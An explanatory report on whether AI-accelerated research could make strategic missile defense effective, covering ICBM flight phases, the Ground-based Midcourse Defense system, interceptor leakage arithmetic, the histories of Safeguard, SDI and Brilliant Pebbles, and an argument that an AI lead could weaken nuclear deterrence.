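# Whether AI-accelerated research could make strategic missile defense effective

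## How strategic missile defense works and what counts as effective

Strategic missile defense is meant to protect a homeland from long-range nuclear missiles. Its main target is the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket with a range above 5,500 km. An ICBM fires its engines for a few minutes, then releases a warhead that coasts through space. The United States has worked on stopping such missiles since the 1950s. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger homeland defense program, which the administration now calls Golden Dome.

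The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) put American spending on missile defense at about $400 billion and found no system that had proved effective against a realistic intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) threat. An attacker can hide a warhead among decoys, which are cheap objects that look like warheads to the defender's sensors. A defender has only a few minutes to hit a missile while it is rising. Building more missiles has also generally cost less than building more defenses. Whether research accelerated by artificial intelligence (AI) could remove these obstacles depends on what a defense has to do while the missile is in the air, and on how much protection counts as success.

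### From launch to impact

Suppose North Korea fires a Hwasong-15, a liquid-fueled ICBM, at Boston. The distance is about 11,000 km and the flight takes about 40 minutes.

The missile's engines burn for up to 289 seconds, a period called the boost phase. Infrared sensors on early-warning satellites can detect the bright exhaust plume within a minute, and the missile is a single large target with the warhead still attached. It is hard to intercept because the defending rocket, called an interceptor, has to reach it before the engines stop. Solid-fueled missiles leave even less time, and North Korea's newer Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. No country has deployed a boost-phase defense against ICBMs.

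At burnout the missile is moving at about 7 km/s. It releases its warhead, which is about a meter long, and the midcourse phase begins. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on most paths from North Korea to the continental United States, and somewhat longer on the way to Boston. The warhead has no engine and meets no air, so gravity alone determines its path. The defender can therefore use a few good radar measurements to calculate where the warhead will be many minutes later and send an interceptor to that point. Because there is no air, the spent final stage, loose fragments and any lightweight decoys travel along with the warhead. The defender has to tell the warhead from everything around it, a task called discrimination.

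The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km. Air resistance slows light objects more than heavy ones, but according to the American Physical Society it strips decoys away only in the last 10 seconds or so before the warhead explodes. The whole phase lasts less than a minute, so an interceptor has to start from very close to the warhead's target. Terminal defenses can therefore protect a city or a command post but not a continent.

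### How the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system works

One deployed system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, defends the continental United States against ICBMs by intercepting them in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors in underground silos, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a network of seven types of sensors and other parts that stretches across 15 time zones.

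Some earlier midcourse designs relied on nuclear explosions to destroy incoming warheads. The present system uses hit-to-kill interception, in which the interceptor carries a homing device, called the kill vehicle, that destroys the warhead by colliding with it. The kill vehicle needs no explosive because, at a closing speed of 10 km/s, each kilogram of it brings about 50 megajoules into the collision, roughly twelve times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Without an explosion, however, a near miss does nothing, so the kill vehicle must hit the warhead directly.

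An engagement starts when early-warning satellites and radars close to the launch site, including two in Japan, report the launch within about a minute. They cue large tracking radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, which follow the warhead and the objects around it, together called the threat cloud. Two more radars, one on a floating platform in the Pacific and one at Clear in Alaska, are meant to distinguish the warhead from the other objects. The fire-control centers use these measurements to calculate possible intercept points and launch interceptors.

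The interceptor's booster accelerates the kill vehicle to about 7.2 km/s and releases it. The kill vehicle is 1.4 meters long and carries a cooled infrared sensor, a computer and small sideways thrusters. About one minute before the collision, the objects in the threat cloud appear to the sensor as points of light. Their shapes begin to show only in the last few seconds. The computer compares the sensor readings with stored data on the warhead's expected appearance, adds any data sent from the ground over a limited radio link, and selects one object. The thrusters then push the kill vehicle into that object's path. Afterwards, operators use radars and satellite sensors to try to determine whether the warhead was destroyed.

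Since any one shot may fail, the plan is to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead. Shooting, checking the result and shooting again only if necessary would use fewer interceptors, but the American Physical Society calls this an untested aspiration for the present system. A distant site also would not have time for a second shot. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, estimated that covering the continental United States in this way would typically take four to nine interceptor sites.

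### Why success against short-range rockets is a poor guide

Supporters of Golden Dome often point to defenses that have worked in war. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle* that missile defense had been very effective in real-world tests in Ukraine and Israel. None of the weapons shot down in those wars was an ICBM.

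Trump first named the American program after Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts simple rockets that fly up to about 70 km at around 1 km/s. Its interceptors explode near the rocket and spray it with fragments. According to published claims, it disables 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages. An ICBM warhead arrives about seven times as fast and from more than a hundred times as far away.

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a closer comparison. Iran launched about 120 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles, and the defenders had enough warning to prepare. About half the missiles failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit the bases and the radar site they were aimed at, and perhaps another ten landed too far off to count. The American Physical Society infers that Israel and the United States intercepted 60% to 80% of the missiles that didn't fail. These were traveling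 at about 3 km/s, less than half the speed of an ICBM warhead.

Most of the interceptors in these conflicts also work inside the atmosphere, where lightweight decoys are useless. Israel's Arrow-3 and the American SM-3 intercept their targets in space, so they are better evidence that hit-to-kill can work at all, but neither has been used against an ICBM in combat.

The larger difference is the damage done by each missile that gets through. A typical Iron Dome target carries the equivalent of about 10 kg of TNT, and even a small nuclear warhead of 10 kilotons is a million times as powerful. The ten missiles that got through in April 2024 did little damage, but they would have caused a national catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads and hit cities.

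### Three standards of success

People who disagree about whether missile defense "works" are often judging it against different tasks.

Stopping a few North Korean missiles is the least demanding task for missile defense, and for decades it was the official goal. In *Golden Dome for America* (2025), the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had 10 or fewer ICBMs and projected that it would have 50 by 2035. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the American system, told Science News that the system is "fully capable" of defeating a rogue nation's attack, and objected that a 2025 American Physical Society study had relied on old data and unclassified reports. Outsiders cannot check the classified data, but they do know that, as of that study, the system had never been tested against several missiles at once, even though a country with ten ICBMs has little reason to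 fire them one at a time.

Defending against a small strike by a major power is part of the same task. The general in charge of Golden Dome, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the program's priority is "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", as the Arms Control Association reported in *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation here means a surprise attack on a country's leaders. Peters argues that a defense that stops a handful of warheads forces an enemy to choose between no attack and a massive one, which would bring massive retaliation. On this view, a defense can be useful without being nearly perfect, and Peters says nobody credible expects an impenetrable shield. The American Physical Society holds that protection becomes decisive only when it is nearly perfect, because a single warhead could kill a million people in a major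 city. The two positions differ more over the purpose of defense than over physics, since Peters is describing what might discourage an attack and the society is describing what would happen if one came anyway.

Blunting a full Russian or Chinese attack is a much larger task. Trump's order, *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), requires plans for defense against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that China's ICBM force will grow from 400 to 700 by 2035, and Russia's from 350 to 400. Some of these missiles carry several warheads. No one can promise to stop them all, so the sensible measure of effectiveness is the share destroyed, or the number of cities and bases that survive.

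Against an opponent of this size, the cost-exchange ratio matters a great deal. This is the amount the defender must spend to cancel one more unit of offense, divided by what that unit costs the attacker. Suppose an extra warhead costs the attacker $40 million (an illustrative figure) and the defender answers it with four interceptors at the current $70 million each. The defender spends $280 million, so the ratio is 7. A rich country might accept that against a poor one. But if the rival has a comparable budget, any ratio well above 1 means the rival can restore its threat for less than the defender spent reducing it.

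The third task is to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on second strike, which is retaliation by nuclear forces that have survived an attack. Because each side could still retaliate, neither attacks. A defense that cannot stop a full attack might still stop the missiles a rival has left after a surprise attack. Panda and Narang (2017) argue in *Deadly Overconfidence* that this is probably the main purpose of American missile defense, since the attacker would not need to find and destroy every missile on the ground. Trump's order does not list removing a rival's second strike as an aim, though it promises to guarantee America's own. Rival planners have to consider the possibility whatever the stated aim, because the same interceptors could be used for it.

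### The arithmetic of leakage

A simple calculation shows how much these tasks differ. A warhead that gets through is called a leaker. If each interceptor has a probability *k* of destroying its target, and shots succeed or fail independently, a warhead survives *n* shots with probability (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of stopping all *W* warheads is [1 − (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>]<sup>*W*</sup>.

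If *k* is 60%, a little above the system's success rate in scripted tests, and the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead, the leak rate is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. The figures below are illustrative and assume no decoys, flawless tracking and enough interceptors for every warhead.

| Warheads in the attack | Interceptors used | Average number of leakers | Chance that none leaks |
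|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.3 | 77% |
| 30 | 120 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 300 | 1,200 | 8 | 0.04% |

American officials have cited figures like those in the top row. In 2010 the head of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that the chance of stopping a single ICBM from Iran was "well in the high 90s", and that it would begin to fall with more than seven missiles. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a post about this testimony on the blog Mostly Missile Defense, calculates that the claim fits the 30 interceptors then in place if four were fired at each missile and each shot had about a 60% chance of success. Trump said in 2017 that one American interceptor works 97% of the time. Panda and Narang think he probably mistook the figure for four interceptors for the figure for one.

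An attack with ten warheads, roughly North Korea's present force, would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one through. Defending against it would use 40 of the 44 interceptors, or four per warhead. An eleventh warhead would use the last four, leaving none for a twelfth. At that rate, the 50 ICBMs projected for 2035 would require 200 interceptors even if each carried a single warhead.

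Against an attack of 300 warheads, the defense destroys more than 97% of them, but about eight cities may still be lost. Far fewer people would die than with no defense, but the country would still be far from safe, and the defense would need 27 times as many interceptors as the United States now has.

The row for 30 warheads fits the third task. If a surprise attack destroys 270 of a rival's 300 warheads, the defense has to stop only the remaining 30. That takes 120 interceptors and gives a 46% chance of escaping retaliation altogether. A defense far too small to blunt a full attack can therefore look threatening to a rival that fears being struck first. But these are very poor odds for the side considering the strike, because they leave a 54% chance that at least one warhead gets through. Panda and Narang argue that even a 3% chance of losing a city should be too much for any president,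 and in this case the president would be choosing to start the war.

### When failures have a common cause

All these figures assume that interceptors fail independently, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Four interceptors of one design have the same sensors, software and parts, so if a design flaw makes the first one miss, the other three will probably miss too. *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time* (Grego, 2017) describes a real case in which a fault in the guidance system of the American interceptors took nearly a decade to diagnose and fix.

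With a single-shot success rate of 60%, the number of warheads that get through can depend heavily on whether interceptors fail for the same reason. If the failures are unrelated, four shots at each warhead let 2.6% of warheads through, or about eight of the 300 on average. If certain conditions defeat every interceptor alike, the second, third and fourth shots add nothing, and 40% get through, or 120 on average.

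Wilkening's model handles this by multiplying the kill probability by the probability of avoiding any failure that would spoil every shot at a given warhead. Such failures include losing track of the warhead, mistaking it for a decoy, and failing to pass its position to the interceptors. If the chance of such a failure is 5%, the leak rate with four shots rises from 2.6% to 7.4%, and the chance of stopping all ten warheads falls from 77% to 46%. Firing more interceptors hardly helps, since the leak rate cannot drop below 5%. Wilkening found that an 80% chance of stopping ten warheads requires at least a 97.8% probability of avoiding these failures for each warhead, whatever the quality or number of the interceptors.

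The 5% might instead be the chance that a hidden flaw affects the entire stock of interceptors. The average number of leakers in the large attack would still be about 22 of 300, but it would combine two very different outcomes. There would be a 95% chance that the defense performs as in the table and a 5% chance that all 300 warheads arrive.

Engineers tend to discover flaws of this kind late. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries were firing at Iraqi missiles so badly built that they broke up and swerved on the way down, which Patriot was not designed to handle. Wilkening estimates that each shot had a 9% to 25% chance of a kill, possibly lower, and well below what engineers had estimated beforehand.

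## Why Safeguard, the Strategic Defense Initiative and later systems fell short

Safeguard, the first American defense against ICBMs, had a weakness that, like Patriot's, could make every interceptor fail at once. A few large radars guided all of its interceptors, so an attacker could disable the whole system by blinding or destroying those radars. Safeguard opened in North Dakota in 1975 and closed within months. Later programs tried lasers and interceptors in orbit, but none has come close to protecting the country from a major attack. How much AI-accelerated research could change this depends on why these programs fell short. Research can supply missing knowledge and lower some costs, but it cannot change the laws of physics or keep an opponent from responding.

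### Sentinel and Safeguard

In the late 1950s Bell Laboratories designed Nike-Zeus to defend American cities and industry against a fairly light attack. It could track only one target and one interceptor at a time. Around 1960 the designers began to expect that a Soviet attack by the early 1970s would be much heavier and would include decoys, radar jamming and chaff (metal strips that reflect radar). This expected Soviet response made Nike-Zeus obsolete before it was deployed. *Chapter 2. Nike-X System*, part of Bell's project history, attributes the new Nike-X design to this forecast.

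Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that any design could keep up. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) quotes him arguing in 1962 that no amount of money could buy an absolute defense against ICBMs. But five years later he announced Sentinel, a thin defense that used parts of Nike-X. Its main purpose, according to Time's *The ABM*, was to stop a Chinese attack of 20 to 30 fairly simple missiles. McNamara conceded that the grounds for it were "marginal", and Time judged that President Lyndon Johnson had approved it at least as much for domestic political reasons as for international ones.

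Sentinel's interceptors carried nuclear warheads because designers did not expect them to hit incoming warheads directly. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) quotes a 1960 Pentagon paper in which the usual planning assumption was a miss of one or two hundred feet. Spartan, the long-range interceptor, was designed to damage warheads in space with X-rays from an explosion of about five megatons. Sprint, the short-range interceptor, was to be launched only after the atmosphere had stripped away light decoys, which left it seconds to reach the warhead. To save time, planners put the Sprints that defended missile silos close to the silos, about 25 miles from their guidance radar, according to *Chapter 3. Sentinel System* in the Bell history.

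In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued in *Scientific American* that even China could get past Sentinel with lightweight decoys, chaff, and high-altitude nuclear explosions, which would leave patches of ionized air that radar could not see through. All of these were easier to make than an ICBM. Bethe was less critical of Sprint. *Time* reported that in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1969, he called Sentinel's components "well designed" and accepted the use of Sprint to protect missile silos. He objected mainly to Spartan, which had to pick out warheads in space, before air resistance could separate them from lighter decoys.

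In March 1969, President Richard Nixon shifted the defense from cities to the silos of American Minuteman ICBMs. The new version, Safeguard, had an easier task because the country could still retaliate if half the silos survived an attack, whereas a defense that loses half the cities has failed. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed the new plan too, calling it piecemeal.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, hoping to avoid a race in which every new defense prompted the other side to build more missiles. The treaty banned mobile and space-based defenses and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Two years later they reduced this to one site each.

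The Safeguard site, near Grand Forks, became fully operational on October 1, 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and in February 1976 the Army began shutting it down. By then the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each missile. Ten missiles with ten warheads each could have exhausted all 100 interceptors, even if the defense fired only one at each warhead and never missed. An attacker could also have aimed its first warheads at the radars, which were too large to hide and so few that losing any would have crippled the defense.

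Lack of knowledge had little to do with why Safeguard fell short. Its radars and interceptors did most of what they were designed to do. Faster research might have produced a non-nuclear interceptor sooner, and perhaps smaller and more numerous radars, but it would not have kept the Soviet Union from adding warheads, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

### Lasers and Nitze's criteria

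On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), had a far harder task than Safeguard because it was meant to protect the population against thousands of Soviet warheads.

The Strategic Defense Initiative's planners concentrated on the boost phase, when one hit could destroy as many as ten warheads along with their decoys. The 1960 Pentagon paper that Baucom quotes had already noted that such a defense would need many thousands of interceptors in orbit, with only a small fraction in position at any moment. Research cannot change this, because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and cannot stay above a missile field.

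Lasers seemed to offer a way round the problem, because light crosses 3,000 km in a hundredth of a second. The physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory promoted the most ambitious design, the X-ray laser. A nuclear explosion would pump energy into a bundle of thin rods, and each rod would emit a beam of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. In theory, one bomb could have hit many missiles. Livermore tried the idea in underground nuclear tests, but physicists at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, found that the detectors could exaggerate the beam's brightness. Nobody built a working weapon. X-rays also do not travel far through air, so the Soviet Union could have protected its missiles by making them burn out lower in the atmosphere.

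In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society published a study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). The panel concluded that the existing candidates needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defense. It also concluded that just learning whether they could be effective and survive an attack would take a decade or more of intensive research. Of the obstacles SDI met, this one most resembles a research problem, because faster experiments and better designs might close a hundredfold gap in power, at least up to the limits that optics and heat impose.

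Better beam weapons would not have been enough to ensure an effective defense, because missiles can be changed too. Commentary (1984), summarizing the critics' case, mentioned spinning the missile so that the beam could not burn through one spot, and polishing it to reflect the light. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) thought the Strategic Defense Initiative was unlikely ever to protect the whole nation and expected it to set off a major expansion of the arms race.

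In February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed three conditions that any missile defense should meet before the United States deployed it. The defense had to be effective, it had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the offense needed to overcome the addition (a cost-exchange ratio below 1). The Reagan administration adopted these criteria, and they remain a good test because they account for the opponent's response.

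The first design SDI proposed to deploy was vulnerable to attack and expensive. By 1987 the program's managers had put lasers aside for the near term and turned to hit-to-kill interceptors, which the Army had demonstrated in June 1984. They planned to keep the interceptors in several hundred orbiting "garages" of ten each, so one Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed ten at once. By April 1988 the estimated cost of the first phase of the whole defense had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion.

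### Brilliant Pebbles

Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, proposed to eliminate the "garages", satellites that would each have held several interceptors. His plan, called Brilliant Pebbles, would put thousands of small interceptors in separate orbits, so an attacker would have to destroy them one at a time. Each would have its own sensors and computer. Once a human commander gave permission, it would find a rising missile and collide with it without further instructions.

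Wood thought Brilliant Pebbles could be built with parts only a little more advanced than those in camcorders and scientific workstations, and that mass production might lower the price of each interceptor to $100,000. At that price, even the 100,000 interceptors he thought a worst-case attack might require would cost about $10 billion. He considered 7,000 a more reasonable number. If these figures had been right, Brilliant Pebbles might have met all three of Nitze's criteria.

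Several expert groups examined Brilliant Pebbles in 1989. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, found no obvious technical "show-stopper", and the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, found no fundamental flaw. JASON also thought that adding interceptors to make up for the lack of central control would probably cost less than central control itself. The Air Force and the SDI office estimated in a joint review that the first phase would cost $55 billion with Brilliant Pebbles and $69 billion with the earlier interceptors. In 1990 the Pentagon chose Brilliant Pebbles as its space-based interceptor.

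In January 1991, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward limited attacks, and the planned number of Brilliant Pebbles interceptors fell from about 4,000 to about 1,000. Congress restricted funding for Brilliant Pebbles and excluded it from the first stage of deployment. On December 1, 1993, under President Bill Clinton, the Pentagon ordered all work on it to stop. The Pentagon had spent nearly $1.1 billion on the program since October 1989.

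### Did politics or technology end it?

Why SDI fell short matters today because Golden Dome revives the idea of space-based interceptors. Trump's 2025 order describes SDI as having ended before it could reach its goal, but Moric argues that SDI could not meet its technical requirements even in its scaled-down form.

The records suggest that the immediate cause of the cancellation was political. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994) attributed the stop order mainly to Congress, which had cut that year's requested funding from $640 million to $35 million. The auditors found the program well managed. Baucom, who was the missile defense program's official historian, traces the cuts to congressional Democrats who wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty. At a hearing in April 1992, Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused SDI's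 director, Henry Cooper, of favoring Brilliant Pebbles over the treaty-compliant site in North Dakota that Congress had asked for. Peters's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* (2026) more broadly blames inconsistent priorities and funding under both parties for the country's limited defenses.

The Clementine space probe, which supporters also cite, did not prove Brilliant Pebbles feasible, although the Heritage Foundation's *Space-based Missile Defense* concludes that it did. Clementine carried sensors developed for Brilliant Pebbles to the Moon in 1994. It tested 23 lightweight SDI technologies, all of which worked, and operated autonomously for one complete lunar orbit. A planned asteroid flyby at 10.8 km/s would have tested its sensors on a small target at close to interception speed, but a computer malfunction first fired its thrusters for 11 minutes and used up its fuel. Even a successful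 flyby would have passed about 100 km from the asteroid, while a Pebble had to hit a missile that was still accelerating.

The flight tests of Brilliant Pebbles showed little about whether the system would work. In August 1990 a faulty bolt cut off the data 81 seconds after launch. In October 1992 the booster broke up and safety officers destroyed it after 55 seconds. These failures were in the rockets that carried the test equipment, so they are not evidence against the Pebbles, but they left the idea without the evidence it needed. According to the Inspector General's audit, the SDI office rated one early flight 90% successful after quietly lowering the goals. Work ended before the two competing contractors could fly their prototypes, and no Pebble ever attempted an interception.

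Estimates of how well a full constellation would perform therefore came from computer simulations. *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the simulations assumed each interceptor would detect, track and hit its target as specified. An earlier internal review had examined ten of SDI's simulations and judged none fully acceptable as a general evaluation tool.

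The cost and weight estimates are the best evidence that the causes were partly technical. Wood said in 1988 that an effective Pebble could weigh 1.5 to 2.5 kg. The vehicle tested in October 1992 weighed 30 kg, and the Heritage Foundation puts the planned interceptor at 45 kg. Cooper later estimated that 1,000 Pebbles would cost $11 billion, including launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement for each. That is $11 million for each position in orbit, or 110 times the $100,000 Wood had hoped for. The comparison is inexact because Wood's figure covered only the interceptor, but a defender also has to pay for the items he left out.

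Politics ended Brilliant Pebbles before testing could show whether it worked. Another decade of well-funded research could have settled the engineering questions and might have lowered the price, but it could not have established how the Soviet Union would respond to the system. JASON had warned of "serious countermeasures threats" and listed six kinds that needed more study, four of which it kept classified.

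### Could anyone trust the software?

A defense against thousands of warheads also needs software to run the battle. On June 28, 1985, David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he believed nobody could make this software trustworthy. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985).

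Parnas began by arguing that software differs from most other engineering. In a bridge or an analog circuit, a small change in conditions generally produces a small change in behavior, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. A program can be in an enormous number of states, and changing one bit can make it behave entirely differently, so testing some cases proves little about the rest. In practice, programmers make software reliable by using it and correcting the errors they find. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that in Vietnam debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers.

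Programmers would have no chance to correct a strategic defense's software through use. Nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over before programmers could repair anything. The designers would have to write the software without knowing what it would face, because an enemy chooses the shape and behavior of its warheads and decoys and can change some of them on the day of battle. The enemy may also destroy sensors and computers in combinations that nobody planned for. The program would be larger than any that existed, and its many parts would keep changing independently.

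Parnas rejected the proposed remedies. Artificial intelligence then often meant programs built from rules of thumb collected from human experts. He thought such programs were unpredictable, and he pointed out that no expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there was nobody to collect the rules from. He was just as doubtful about proving mathematically that the software was correct, because the programs whose proofs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long. More fundamentally, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

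Officials in the SDI office replied that a research program existed to find better methods, and that simulation could provide realistic tests. The panel that Parnas had left, later known as the Eastport Study Group, agreed that a tightly centralized system might be impossible to program. It recommended a loose network of parts that could fight on their own and that engineers could test separately. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as evidence that very large distributed systems could be dependable. The comparison looked weaker in January 1990, when one programming error caused failures that spread from switch to switch and disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

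Brilliant Pebbles followed Eastport's advice, since each interceptor would carry its own battle plan. Wood claimed that this would make the problems of complexity and testing manageable or eliminate them. A single Pebble is easier to test than a national control system, but if thousands of them run the same program, an error in it can disable them all.

Parnas's standard of success is also open to challenge. He took literally Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which requires software that is nearly certain to work the first time. A defense meant to make an attacker unsure of success can tolerate more doubt about its software. This objection doesn't weaken his case against a shield that a country could rely on, but it limits what his argument proves about more modest systems.

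His case has weakened most where it depends on the limits of people's ability to write and check large programs. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof of correctness for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI systems can now write large programs and generate proofs for a computer to check, which is greatly reducing the labor that kept such proofs rare. They could prove that messages between interceptors never deadlock, that calculations finish on time, or that the network keeps working after it loses a given number of sensors. The AT&T failure came from roughly the kind of error that such proofs would rule out. These proofs would remove much of the risk that comes from a program's size, but each would hold only under its stated assumptions about the hardware and the damage to the system.

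A program can be proved to meet its specification and still fail because the specification is wrong. Suppose a program provably fires at every object whose infrared signal matches a stored description of a warhead. If the enemy cools its warheads so that they no longer fit the description, the program will ignore them while still meeting its specification. AI could help by generating many more kinds of attack than a human team would and running millions of simulated battles against them, but those simulations would still need checking against the real world. GAO gave an example from civil aviation. After a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in May 1991, investigators used a flight simulator to reproduce the accidental deployment of a thrust reverser, and the simulation indicated that a pilot could keep control. Wind-tunnel data later showed that the software was wrong, and in the corrected simulation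 the aircraft rolled onto its back. Missile defense simulations would be harder to check, because designers would have to model an enemy's secret weapons rather than an aircraft they could measure.

### The treaty ends and the midcourse system begins

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. That December he ordered the Pentagon to deploy a defense against a few long-range missiles by 2004. The result was the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system.

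After the Pentagon exempted the Missile Defense Agency from its normal rules for moving a weapon from development to production, the agency placed its first interceptor in a silo in July 2004. In the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave its silo. The deployed design did not hit a target until September 2006. In 2008 the agency began to field a newer kill vehicle, again before the design had hit a target. The new vehicle missed in both of its tests in 2010 and first hit a target in 2014. Each time, the agency had to find and repair faults in interceptors it already counted as part of the defense.

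Testers also made it easier to tell warheads from decoys as the deadline approached, using fewer decoys after the early flights (GAO, *Missile Defense*, 2002). Starting with simple tests is sensible, but the government deployed the system before the harder tests took place. It therefore bought the interceptors without knowing how they would cope with the countermeasures that Garwin and Bethe described in 1968.

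The treaty and Congress alone are hard to blame for the shortcomings of missile defense after 2002. No treaty has stood in the way since then, and Moric puts American spending on ballistic missile defense over the past two decades at more than $200 billion. Peters can fairly answer that this money never paid for the defense that SDI had planned, because until 2016 the law called only for protection against a "limited" attack, and the United States deployed no interceptors in space. The period since the treaty withdrawal therefore shows that the main obstacles to ground-based defense outlasted the political ones, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the case for Brilliant Pebbles as it stood in 1993.

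The table sorts the obstacles by type and gives a judgment on each.

| Obstacle | Program | Type | Could faster research have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors too inaccurate to do without nuclear warheads | Sentinel, Safeguard | Missing knowledge | Yes, and ordinary research did so by 1984 |
| A few large, exposed radars | Safeguard | Physics and cost | Partly, with smaller and more numerous sensors |
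| Soviet missiles with several warheads each | Safeguard, SDI | Opponent's response and cost | Only by making interceptors cheaper than warheads |
| Light decoys that travel with the warhead in space | Sentinel, SDI, midcourse system | Physics and opponent's response | Partly, with better sensors, until the attacker changes the decoys |
| Lasers at least 100 times too weak | SDI | Missing knowledge | Possibly, within the limits of optics and heat |
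| Most orbiting interceptors out of position | SDI, Brilliant Pebbles | Physics | No, though it could make each interceptor cheaper or faster |
| Unproven performance and uncertain price | Brilliant Pebbles | Missing knowledge | Yes, though the answer might have been unfavorable |
| Programs too large for people to write and check | SDI | Missing knowledge | Largely |
| No trustworthy specification and no realistic test | SDI, midcourse system | Opponent's secrecy | No |
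| Treaty limits and loss of political support | Safeguard, Brilliant Pebbles | Politics | No, though good test results might have won votes |
| Deployment before adequate testing | Midcourse system | Political deadline | Only if flight tests had also become faster |

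## Three views of what AI-accelerated research could change

Most writers on AI and missile defense treat the subject as part of a wider question, which is whether a country with a large lead in AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival and escape retaliation. Some think AI could make interceptors so cheap that a rival could no longer defeat them by adding missiles. Others expect the attacker to stay ahead, because decoys and extra warheads are simple to add and a national defense takes years to build. A third view is that a defense too weak to stop a full attack would still matter against a small arsenal, or the remains of a large one.

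### The case that AI could reverse the balance

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a detailed argument for a reversal in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that to win a nuclear war by striking first, a country would have to find and destroy its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, keep the rival from launching while the attack was on its way, and intercept any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale holds that all of this is physically possible but has been too expensive to do on the necessary scale.

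For missile defense, he reasons from the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of an interceptor divided by the cost of the missile it stops. In his example, each additional missile costs the attacker $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10 and the defender runs out of money first. If AI brought the interceptor's cost down to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and the attacker would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

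He expects the savings to come from intellectual work, which accounts for much of the price of a rocket or satellite, so his forecast does not depend on better robots. A star tracker, the small camera that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, which the maker has to recover from a few sales. Military products also require extra documentation and staff with security clearances, whose wages add to the cost. An AI system would need clearing only once, however many copies a contractor ran.

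In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an earlier and longer assessment, Pimpale describes a defense with hundreds of ground-based interceptors that each carry tens of small kill vehicles, about 100,000 more interceptors in orbit, and lasers to help tell warheads from decoys. He thinks AI could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, and he estimates the orbital layer would cost roughly $20 billion. He writes that the necessary components have existed since the Strategic Defense Initiative, but nobody could afford to make enough of them.

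Cheaper research would not help the defender if the rival had it too. If AI cut costs tenfold on both sides, the interceptor in Pimpale's example would cost $1 million and the missile $100,000, and the ratio would still be 10. His argument therefore depends on a gap in AI between the two countries. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, with either the United States or China well ahead of the other, and with Russia relying on open-source models that are several years behind. He put the American lead over China at only about seven months and does not know which country will be ahead in the 2030s. But he thinks one country's lead will probably widen, because a better AI speeds up research on its successor. He also suspects that companies stay level today because researchers carry secrets between them, and governments may stop this.

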